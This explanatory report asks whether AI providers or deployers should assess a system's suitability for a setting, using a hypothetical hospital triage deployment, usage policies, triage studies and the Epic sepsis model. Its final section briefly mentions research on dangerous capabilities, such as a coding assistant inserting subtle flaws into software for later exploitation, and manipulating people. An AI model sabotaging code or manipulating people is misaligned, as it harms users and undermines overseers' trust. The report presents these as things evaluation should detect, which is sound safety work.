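# Should AI Providers Assess Where Their Systems Are Used? Suitability Assessments and Contractual Use Restrictions

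## Providers, deployers and two ways to keep AI out of unsuitable settings

An AI system that works well in one setting can fail badly in another. Organisations have two main ways of keeping a system out of unsuitable settings. A suitability assessment is a documented, evidence-based judgement of whether a system is fit for a particular use in a particular place. An excluded-use clause is a term in a contract or licence that forbids named uses, or warns that the maker did not design the product for them. People disagree about who should carry out the assessment and how much a clause achieves once a customer has agreed to it.

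In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants help with triage, which means sorting emergency patients by how urgently they need care. It chooses a chat model that can also draft contracts and write code, and buys access from a cloud company that resells the developer's model. A software firm builds the screen the triage nurse uses. The model's terms restrict medical use.

The hospital is invented, but terms like these exist. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November for the company's Claude models, classes interpreting a person's symptoms for triage and setting triage priority as high-risk uses. Anthropic allows both if a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation reviews it before anyone acts on it, and if the patient is told that AI helped to produce it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contain a similar rule against automating high-stakes medical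 actions without human review. Anthropic's *usage policy update* of 2025 confined the company's high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses, so a tool that only nurses see could arguably have escaped them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the changes to the health requirements as a clarification.

### The supply chain

The provider is the company that develops a model and supplies it to others, and is called the vendor when discussing the sale. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The reseller and the application builder come between them, and the patient, who has not agreed to anything, is at the end of the chain.

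Each of them knows something the others don't. The provider knows how it trained the model and which tests the model failed, but it may never learn that the hospital exists. OpenAI, for instance, requires companies to get its approval before they pass on direct access to its models, but a firm that only builds a model into its own product needs no approval. OpenAI would therefore know about the reseller but might never hear of the triage screen.

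The reseller knows the hospital as a paying customer, but its own usage rules may not match the provider's. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. These policies list forbidden and restricted uses and bind customers through the terms of service or the licence. Amazon's cloud business was then distributing models from Anthropic and six other developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the 127 kinds of restriction that Klyman counted. To honour them all, Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different policies, and Klyman saw little evidence that such platforms had built the tools to do so. Anthropic's policy also applies to customers who come through cloud providers and resellers, so the hospital has two sets of rules to read.

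The software firm knows what instructions the model receives and which parts of the patient's record it sees. The hospital knows its patients, its overnight staffing, and what happens to someone it wrongly sends back to the waiting room. The patient knows the symptoms but, without a disclosure rule, may not know that a model was involved in the decision. Real chains are often shorter than this one. A hospital with its own programmers is both builder and deployer, and a large customer may buy directly from the provider.

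### What a deployment context includes

The deployment context consists of the task, the users, the people affected, the surrounding equipment and procedures, and the consequences of an error. A change in any of these can make a good system perform badly, and evidence from emergency triage shows this unusually clearly.

A model's performance can depend on the form in which a task arrives. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on assigning emergency department patients to one of five urgency levels. The models did this from completed records and also from conversations between a nurse and a patient, which they read as the conversations unfolded. The study measured agreement with the correct level using quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement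 expected by chance, and a miss by three levels is penalized far more than a miss by one. On completed records, the models scored between 0.592 and 0.701. On a sample of 50 conversations, where each model could decide when it had enough information to answer, the best score was 0.295, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had led on the records, scored 0.215. Three expert clinicians who read the same conversations all scored above 0.88.

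The models' answers depended mostly on the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint, and barely changed when the researchers deleted later turns. Yet the two models asked to list warning signs from those later turns could do so, which means they detected the information but did not use it to change their decisions. The conversations in the comparison with clinicians were machine-written, which is a weakness, but the models also failed to improve with more evidence on a separate set that emergency clinicians had written by hand. A newer model would need its own test, but a hospital that bought a model because of its record-based score would have learned little about how it behaves at the nurse's desk, before the record is complete.

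The harm an error can do also depends on the context, and an average can hide it. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of five models on emergency triage, all five landed within one level of the human label more than 82% of the time. That might be tolerable for sorting customer complaints, but in triage the errors fell heavily on the patients they could harm most. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the five, rated 78% of the patients who needed resuscitation, the most urgent category, one level too low.

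Whether a system suits a setting also depends on who uses it. Suppose the hospital moved the screen from the nurse's desk to a kiosk in the waiting room, where patients would use it themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial close to that situation, with 1,298 British adults and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Given the full scenario, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models to work through the scenario named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that mostly relied on web searches or what they already knew. In more than half of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command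 R+, all old by now, and a current one may be better at asking for missing information. The hospital could find out whether it asks well enough only by watching patients use it.

The institution is the easiest part of the context to overlook. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, argues that a sound model can still do harm inside an organisation with poor incentives or weak oversight, and criticises the EU's AI Act for putting a multinational with in-house lawyers and audit procedures in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with an off-the-shelf tool. The argument also applies to the hospital. A rule that a qualified person must review every recommendation protects patients on a well-staffed afternoon, but less so on a night when one nurse has a full waiting room and has learned to click "accept".

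### Why general-purpose models make the question harder

A pacemaker company builds each model for one job, so it can test the device for that job on the kind of patient who will carry it, and write instructions for the doctors who will implant it. EU law calls the use for which a maker presents its product the "intended purpose", and this purpose determines what needs to be tested.

The provider of a general-purpose model sells it for thousands of purposes, and the buyer picks the purpose, often after the sale. No provider can test its model in every medical, legal or educational setting where a customer might use it. OpenAI once required developers who built on its models to submit their applications for review, and until October 2022 they had to wait for approval, according to the changelog it publishes with its policies. In November 2022 the company stopped requiring developers to register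 applications and turned to monitoring for violations.

General tests of medical knowledge don't reliably show how well people will do when they use a model. Bean and colleagues tested their models on licensing-exam questions matched to the ten scenarios. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly, but people who used it on the scenario itself succeeded less than 20% of the time.

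The difficulty is smaller when a provider commits to a specific use. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, which gave outside researchers a definite use to test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the tool on 60 written cases, each under 16 conditions, and found that it rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. The test involved written cases rather than patients, and a consumer tool rather than a hospital system. It still bears on real use, because OpenAI had reported about 40 million daily users within weeks of the launch, as Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* notes. By contrast, the provider of the chat model in the hospital example has never offered it as a triage tool and has restricted that use in its terms.

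### Unreliable uses and objectionable uses

A system may be unsuitable for a setting because it is not reliable enough there, or because the use would be wrong even if the system worked perfectly. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask whether better performance would remove the objection. If the chat model triaged as well as an experienced nurse, most of the case against using it for triage would disappear. But making a model better at tracking people through a city without their consent would strengthen the case against using it for that.

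An assessment can measure only reliability. Evidence that a surveillance system identifies faces correctly in all weathers doesn't show whether anyone should build it. Contracts can restrict uses because the system is unreliable or because the use is objectionable even when the system works well, and providers tend to mix the two kinds of restriction. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty and the automation of medical decisions without human review under the same heading, though the first is objectionable however well the model writes the essay and the second is mostly a worry about mistakes. Anthropic separates the two kinds more clearly. It generally bans weapons design and predictive policing, though it may tailor the restrictions for some government customers, and it lists triage separately, among the uses it permits with safeguards.

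The two kinds of restriction can overlap. A ban on letting a model recommend prison sentences can rest on the model's errors, on the belief that a person should answer for such a decision, or on both. The same is true of human review of triage. Anthropic asks for a qualified person who stays responsible for the outcome, and a hospital might want that even if the model never erred. The distinction still matters in practice, because a hospital that gets good results in a trial has a reason to ask the provider to relax a restriction based on unreliability, whereas no trial result would support a similar request about a ban on covert surveillance.

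Some restrictions have neither of these reasons behind them and instead protect the provider's own business. Klyman found that 16 of the 30 developers forbade customers to use their models to build a competing service, while only 8 restricted medical advice. These counts date from April 2024, and the policies have changed a good deal since.

### Model cards

A model card resembles both an assessment and a contract. Developers publish it alongside a model to describe the model's intended uses, the uses they consider out of scope, and often some test results. Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts, and that licences and terms of service generally don't refer to them. Developers are therefore advising against the uses they list as out of scope, and customers remain free to go ahead with them.

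The gap is widest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. EleutherAI, a research group, warned in the model card for GPT-NeoX 20B that users should not deploy it as it was or let it interact with people without supervision. It released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no restrictions on use. Microsoft's card for Phi-2 likewise put production use without prior evaluation out of scope, but the licence allowed it. If the hospital had downloaded either model and connected it to the triage desk, it would have ignored sound advice without breaching the licence.

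A model card does not oblige anyone to assess suitability, but it can help a hospital that wants to, because it may be the only place where the developer has written down what the model is bad at.

### Who should assess

There are three main positions on who owes that duty. The first is that the provider should assess, so the developer of the chat model would gather evidence about emergency triage before letting hospitals use the model for it. The second is that the deployer should, so the hospital would test the model with its own nurses and patients before relying on it. The third splits the duty between the provider, which tests the model's general behaviour and reports its limits, and someone further down the chain, who tests the particular use. Whoever owes the duty could also pay an outsider to do the work. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who had no part in the ChatGPT Health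 test, said in a comment on it to Mount Sinai that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional".

Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, civil society groups and academics, has published a version of this split. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends that providers evaluate a model's intended and foreseeable unintended uses and disclose its limitations. It leaves the evaluation of specific uses to "downstream application developers". In the example, that is the software firm that built the nurse's screen. The phrase does not include the hospital, which knows the patients.

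## How to assess whether a system suits a setting

The assessment follows roughly the same steps whoever does it. Assessors describe the setting, list what could go wrong there, decide how often each failure is tolerable, test the system under realistic conditions, record what the tests didn't settle, and decide whether the system suits the setting. They repeat the work when the model or the setting changes. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and nuclear plants have worked this way for decades, and many proposals for assessing AI use tools from those fields.

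### Describing the setting

Carmakers describe the setting for a self-driving system with an operational design domain, the conditions in which they have designed the system to work and shown that it works safely. These include road type, speed, weather and time of day. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on a city street or in snow.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed extending the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf objected that most auditors examined a model's general properties without specifying where it would be used. Without that limit, a general-purpose model has more applications, and so more risks, than anyone can evaluate. She replaced road conditions with five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system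 through which harm can arise (such as its data or its interface), protected characteristics such as age and language, and the organisation's own assets. She wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She pointed out that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

For the triage screen, the description might read: "The patients are adults who walk in and speak English. A trained nurse types in what they say, and at least two nurses are on duty. The hospital uses one named version of the model with a fixed set of instructions. Children and ambulance arrivals are outside the domain." Someone also has to notice when these conditions no longer hold. The software can switch itself off when the roster shows only one nurse, but it can't reliably detect when a patient's English is too weak for the nurse's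 notes to be accurate.

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers similar ground. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In the Map function, an organisation records the system's intended purposes, the settings where it expects to use the system, the laws and norms that apply there, the system's knowledge limits, and how people will oversee its output. The organisation also looks at risks from components that other companies supply, which for the hospital would include the model. NIST expects the organisation to learn enough from this work to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. A hospital that found it could not keep two nurses at the desk overnight could limit the project to daytime, or drop it, before paying for any tests.

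### Listing the hazards

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In Khlaaf's method, the assessor goes through the headings of the operational design domain and asks what hazards each could produce, alone or in combination with the others. The assessor gives each hazard a severity, from minor to catastrophic, and a likelihood, from improbable to frequent. In Khlaaf's example, a clinic uses a skin-cancer classifier on non-white skin, but the training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. She rates that hazard critical and probable. After rating a hazard, the assessor proposes mitigations, rates it again, and continues until the remaining risk is acceptable.

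The hospital's list might begin like this, with severities on Khlaaf's scale:

| Hazard | What brings it about | Severity | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks an emergency patient as able to wait | The patient mentions a minor complaint first and the warning sign later | Catastrophic | The nurse asks a fixed set of warning-sign questions before opening the screen |
| The nurse accepts a wrong ranking without checking it | A full waiting room and a model that is usually right | Catastrophic | The screen hides the ranking until the nurse has entered her own |
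| The service stops responding | An outage at the provider or the reseller | Major | Staff keep practising triage without the screen |

Published tests can suggest hazards that a planning meeting would miss. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* included some patient messages in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation nearly twelvefold, mostly towards less urgent care. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6, but relatives play down symptoms at triage desks often enough that this belongs on the list of hazards.

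The reviewing nurse can also be a source of failure. Khlaaf warns that developers often point to a "human in the loop" without specifying what the person should do. A reviewer may be there to catch errors, slow a process down, or be accountable afterwards, and someone who can do one of these jobs may be unable to do another. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) adds that oversight can fail because staff don't feel safe disagreeing with the system.

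### Setting a tolerable failure rate

Khlaaf offers no method for estimating how likely a hazard is, and describes this as an open problem for AI systems. The hospital still needs an estimate, because without one it can't set a pass mark for its test.

Choosing that number is partly a moral decision. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) call judging what risk is acceptable arguably the hardest step in the safety engineering of general-purpose AI. They interpret the EU's AI Act to mean that a safety team or its managers should not make the moral part of this judgement alone and should investigate what society finds acceptable. In older fields, an engineer may be able to look up the threshold in a standard that the legislator has approved, but they write that there are no such shortcuts at the edge of innovation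 in general-purpose AI.

An assessment can start by comparing the system with current practice. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two chat models with physicians' assessments of about 1,500 patients. The nurses chose the physician's urgency level for 53.1% of patients, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The study treats the physician's level as correct, and both models are now old. Still, a hospital that required near-perfect agreement with physicians would be setting a standard that its own nurses might not meet.

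Overall agreement is also the wrong measure for the worst hazard on the list, a missed emergency, in which a nurse using the screen sends a patient who needs immediate treatment to the waiting room. Suppose the hospital decides that this must happen to fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the patients who come to the desk. A department with 70,000 patients a year would then expect fewer than seven missed emergencies a year. The limit sounds less strict as a share of the patients who need immediate treatment. If 1 patient in 100 needs it, nurses could miss nearly 1 in 100 of those patients and still meet the limit.

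### How many cases the test needs

Call the true rate of missed emergencies p, and assume that the test cases are independent of each other. Each case has a probability of 1 − p of passing without a miss, so n cases in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The hospital wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. This means that a system with a rate of p or worse should get through the test without a miss at most 5% of the time:

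(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is −2.996. When p is small, the denominator is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 cases with no misses (29,956 by the exact formula). At 200 patients a day, collecting them would take five months.

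Now suppose that the nurse and the model miss one emergency during those five months. To find how often a bad system would do this well or better, the hospital adds the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none. If λ is the expected number of misses, n times p, the sum is very close to e^(−λ)(1 + λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 4.74. The hospital can claim only that the rate is below 4.74 in 30,000, or about 1 in 6,300. To support its original claim with one miss, it would have needed about 47,400 cases.

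Extending the test to 47,400 cases after seeing the miss doesn't fully solve this, because a system exactly at the limit would then have two chances to pass and would do so about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The hospital has to set its stopping rule before the test starts.

Good systems will also often fail the test. A system with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the rate the hospital allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a miss.

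Updating the model halfway through the test weakens the result more than a single missed emergency would. If the provider replaces the model after 15,000 clean cases and the next 15,000 are also clean, the hospital has only 15,000 cases on the version it will use, which supports a claim of 1 in 5,000. To pool the two halves, the hospital would have to assume that both versions miss emergencies equally often, which the test was supposed to find out. If the first 15,000 cases were completed records, the hospital could run them through the new version overnight. It can't do that with live conversations, because the new version may ask different questions and the patients are no longer there to answer them.

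The hospital could get similar evidence from far fewer cases. Only a patient who needs immediate treatment can become a missed emergency, so if 1 patient in 100 does, only about 300 of the 30,000 cases could produce a miss. The hospital could instead test about 300 emergencies drawn at random from its own past patients, provided it knows how common emergencies are. It has to identify those patients by what happened to them afterwards, because choosing the ones whom nurses recognised as emergencies at the time would leave out the patients whom nurses find hard to recognise.

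Rejecting a bad system takes far less evidence than approving a good one. A model that misses one emergency in six has less than a 3% chance of catching all of 20 independent emergencies, so a small pilot would almost certainly expose it.

Khlaaf objects to safety methods that treat failures as random. A hardware component may wear out at random, but software fails systematically, and the same flaw can cause the same failure whenever the triggering conditions recur. The rule of three can still work for such a system if the test cases are a random sample of the patients it will be used on. The randomness then comes from the patients, so even if the model always fails on the same kind of patient, that kind will appear in the test about as often as in practice.

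The cases also have to be independent. The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies rests on only four written cases, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). Two described asthma attacks and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each appeared in 16 variants, and 33 of the 64 responses under-triaged the patient. Those responses are much weaker evidence about emergencies in general than responses to 64 different cases would be.

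### Making the test resemble the real thing

The form of the test can change the result as much as the choice of model. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health told it to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. According to Advisory Board (2026), a health-care research firm, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that people don't use the product this way and that OpenAI designed it for follow-up questions.

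Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format mattered, using other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. They gave five models their own asthma case, 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

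That seems to vindicate OpenAI, but a second experiment gave less clear results. The researchers gave six models the original study's 60 cases, both in the original format and rewritten in a patient's voice with free-text answers. The models scored slightly worse overall in free text, 78.7% against 81.8%. On the four emergency cases, the apparent rate of under-triage was 17% in the original format and 50% in free text. In all of those free-text failures, the model had told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and the scorers had to decide whether that counted as an emergency. A physician who reviewed 15 disputed answers agreed with the original answer key on only 6. The hospital therefore has to test its own screen in the form nurses will use, and decide what counts as a miss before anyone sees the results.

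The users are the hardest part to reproduce, and the trial by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence that they matter. People who used the models named the right condition far less often than the models did alone. For triage, knowing what to do next matters more than naming the condition. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that the models alone got the next step right 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. So even without users, the models gave the wrong advice on the next step in more than four cases out of ten, and a test of how well they named conditions would not have revealed this.

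Small differences in how users word a question could lead to dangerous advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who told GPT-4o about the same kind of bleeding around the brain. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. A test with one fixed wording per case would have produced only one of these answers.

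The models in the trial were state of the art in late 2024. The Oxford team plans further studies in other languages and over time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used much newer models but no human participants, so their results can't show whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed.

Nurses know more than the public about which symptoms matter, but experts do not always use a model well. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself.

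Bean and colleagues also tried having a second model play the patient, which is cheaper, but the simulations did not predict the failures that occurred with real people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that the usual evaluations begin after someone has turned the patient's worry into a clear medical question. It scores what the model does before that point: whether it asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, judges urgency sensibly when information is missing, and leaves a record that a clinician can take over. Nurses already do much of this at the triage desk, so the hospital would want to know whether the screen helps or hinders them.

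### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have relied on a developer's own test before. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scored patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked those scores on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the result at Michigan was 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

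In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

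The hospital could make the same mistake by treating the urgency level a nurse recorded as the right answer. A model that matched the nurses perfectly would also miss every emergency they missed. Outcomes such as admission to intensive care within a day take longer to collect, but they don't depend on whether the nurse was right.

### Writing down what the evidence does not cover

Model providers don't know which products their models will end up in, and makers of car parts have the same problem. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", which is a component designed without a particular car in mind. A chipmaker assumes a plausible car, designs and tests the chip for that car, and publishes its assumptions of use, the conditions that the finished car must meet for the chipmaker's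 safety evidence to apply. For example, the chipmaker might assume that a separate circuit restarts the chip if it freezes. The carmaker checks every assumption against the real design, and if one is false, somebody has to change the car or analyse the chip again.

Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review triage recommendations resembles a chipmaker's assumption of use in that it sets a condition on the product around the model. However, a chipmaker also gives a result that holds when its conditions are met, such as a failure rate. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't estimate how many emergencies the model would miss with a nurse reviewing its work. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) proposes guidance that is closer to the engineering practice. It would explain how and why general-purpose models depart from what people intend, which would help product builders work out what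 each kind of failure could do in their own setting.

The hospital can bring its evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear, defence and car industries have relied on safety cases for decades. The hospital would start with one main claim, break it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. The main claim might be that missed emergencies stay below 1 in 10,000 in the setting the hospital has described. That depends on smaller claims, for instance that the test cases resemble the hospital's patients, that nurses overrule bad rankings, and that the hospital is using the version it tested. This structure makes weak points easy to find. A reader might notice that the claim about nurses depends on two weeks of observation, all on day shifts.

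Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that leading AI developers now include safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins et al. define a safety case as an argument about deployment "in a given context". By that definition, a hospital can't just adopt one that a developer wrote for a model in general.

*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, addresses the hospital's problem more directly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan consider engineers who build closed general-purpose models into safety-critical products. They warn that the way developers make these models can be more complex than established methods, which assume a specific context, were meant to handle. The paper builds on the BIG argument, named for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced safety case covers privacy and fairness as well as safety. An integrated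 one connects technical results to social and ethical questions in a way that others can trace. A grounded one follows long-established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk. For the hospital, this would mean reporting missed emergencies separately for patients with weak English, and linking the test results to the night roster. The approach can help the hospital organise its argument, but it can't supply the missing evidence about a model whose training data and internal workings the hospital can't inspect.

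### Can any test cover open-ended use?

Sceptics can object that no test set represents open-ended use. A carmaker can list types of road and weather, but patients can describe their symptoms in too many ways to list, and a random sample of this year's patients won't include patients from an epidemic that starts next year. The rule of three supports conclusions only about patients like those in the sample.

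The objection is correct about the open-ended use, but the hospital can still assess a narrower one. It could replace the free conversation with fixed questions, limit the screen to a list of common complaints, and have the nurse triage patients with other complaints without it. Each restriction reduces the range of inputs the test has to represent. The inputs remain somewhat open-ended as long as anyone types free text, so the hospital also has to keep checking real cases after launch.

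A more drastic restriction would have the nurse rank each patient first and allow the model only to suggest a higher priority. If the model failed to spot an emergency, the patient would stay where the nurse had put them, so the hospital would no longer need 30,000 clean cases to show that the model's reassurance was safe. It would instead need evidence about false alarms. At Michigan, only 12% of the patients for whom Epic's model raised an alert went on to have sepsis, so staff had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. An alarm that is usually wrong takes nurses away from other patients, and they learn to ignore it. Nurses might also look less carefully because they expect the model to catch their mistakes, and the hospital could find that out only by observing them at the desk.

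These restrictions remove much of what made a general-purpose model attractive. A fixed questionnaire may do no better than ordinary triage software, in which case the hospital should buy the ordinary software.

### Deciding, and when to decide again

The hospital can decide in stages. It can first run the model on real patients without showing nurses the rankings, then compare those rankings with the patients' outcomes. This provides representative cases without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. It doesn't show how nurses will respond to the rankings, so a closely supervised trial on a few shifts would have to follow.

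*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used silent running to compare two versions of Epic's sepsis model. When four American health systems switched to the second version, they kept the first scoring patients in the background. Across 227,091 hospital visits, the second version did better at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92.

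But its scores did not mean the same thing everywhere, even though each site had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The University of Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients. The researchers advise every institution that adopts the model to validate it locally.

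A new model version therefore needs a new assessment, even if it is better on average, and so does a change in the setting. For the hospital, that could be a new group of patients, a cut in night staffing, a rewrite of the model's instructions or a redesign of the screen. The safety case helps limit the work because it records which claims depend on the thing that changed. For example, a new screen would not affect the hospital's count of its emergencies, but it would undermine the evidence on how nurses respond to rankings.

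Reassessment helps only if someone acts on the result. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model.

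## Who is in a position to make the assessment

The University of Michigan could check Epic's sepsis model because it had the staff and data to do so, which many hospitals lack. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that of 2,425 American hospitals that use predictive models, only 61% evaluate accuracy locally and 44% check for bias, with rural hospitals and those in deprived areas well behind richer health systems. Meanwhile, hospitals are adopting newer tools quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The organisation that knows the setting best often can't test a model in it, which is one reason to ask the provider to make the assessment.

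### The case for the provider

The provider knows how the model was trained, how it has failed so far, and when the next version will arrive. An update could force a hospital to restart a test that has already run for months, and only the provider can foresee this. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) write in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that there is no substitute for a developer's own evaluations, because its researchers know more about the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. Users know their own use best, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that they may be unaware of limitations discovered further up the supply chain.

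One test can also serve many customers. If a model fixates on the first complaint a patient mentions, as the models that Srirag and colleagues tested did, it probably does so in most emergency departments, so hospitals don't each need to test for it.

A provider with no duty to investigate how its systems are used may be better off not investigating. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes this argument about misuse. A developer that finds its model producing dangerous text can train the model to stop, and so avoid bad press. But if it finds that criminals could use the model for hacking, through requests that each look innocent, it may have no way to prevent this. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model with that use, so it is "much better for them to not find out".

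The same incentive applies to a use that the provider restricts. If the chat model's developer tested it on triage and got a bad result, the developer would have a written record that it knew of the danger. It would benefit little from a good result, since it doesn't sell the model for triage. OpenAI had more reason to test ChatGPT Health. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that in some settings software providers have pushed risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users have little practical control over the software.

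### The case against

A provider can't see the setting in which its system is used, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters more for general-purpose models than for older systems. A system built for one task has an obvious target to measure against and a limited range of inputs, and different evaluators can reproduce each other's results. Developers of general-purpose models instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and customers then change the model's behaviour with their own instructions or further training. Wang and colleagues conclude that many harms appear only when a model is combined with an application, and they want regulators to focus mainly on uses and their consequences.

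They also doubt that providers can foresee most of those uses, because providers don't usually build a system together with the customer, as makers of single-purpose systems often do. This objection is weak for triage, which Anthropic has plainly foreseen because it names it in its usage policy. But Anthropic can't foresee the night roster at a particular hospital. Wang and colleagues themselves reject exempting providers from responsibility, because providers keep control over the core of the system.

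The provider also has an interest in the answer, since a favourable one brings in customers. Moving the duty to the hospital would give it to another interested party, since the hospital may have already paid for the software and be counting on it to save nurses' time. *agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a way to assess changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could choose a measure of loss or a margin that favours approval. A hospital would be doing this if it decided after its test that "see a doctor today" counted as catching an emergency.

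A duty to assess could also shut out small developers, depending on what it covers. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidance from a group at Berkeley, puts most of the work on developers of the largest models. It describes the expected costs as minimal for firms that build applications on those models, because the most expensive parts generally don't apply to them. But that estimate is for general risk management. A trial of a triage product with real nurses and patients would cost much more, and a university group that releases an open-weight model could not pay for one.

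A provider that had to approve every use would also gain power over other organizations, because it would decide which hospitals and software firms could go ahead. Wang and colleagues observe that a few providers already have an outsized influence over who can build and sell products based on general-purpose AI. If OpenAI brought back the approvals it required until 2022, it would be ruling on health products that compete with its own. This is a good argument against making providers approve uses, but a weaker one against making them test their models and publish the results, since a provider can report how its model performs on triage cases and leave the decision to the hospital.

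### Dangerous capabilities and unreliable answers

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies a context. In phishing, their example, a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a reminder of a deadline and a request to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, so Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to sit outside the model, in email scanners for example.

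Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or manipulating people, and whether it tends to use them harmfully. They argue that rules based only on where a model is used can miss these dangers, because a sufficiently dangerous model could pose risks even in a setting that seems low-risk. One capability on their list is a coding assistant's ability to insert subtle flaws into software for someone to exploit later. A company that assessed only the assistant's usefulness would check whether the code ran, but might never look for sabotage.

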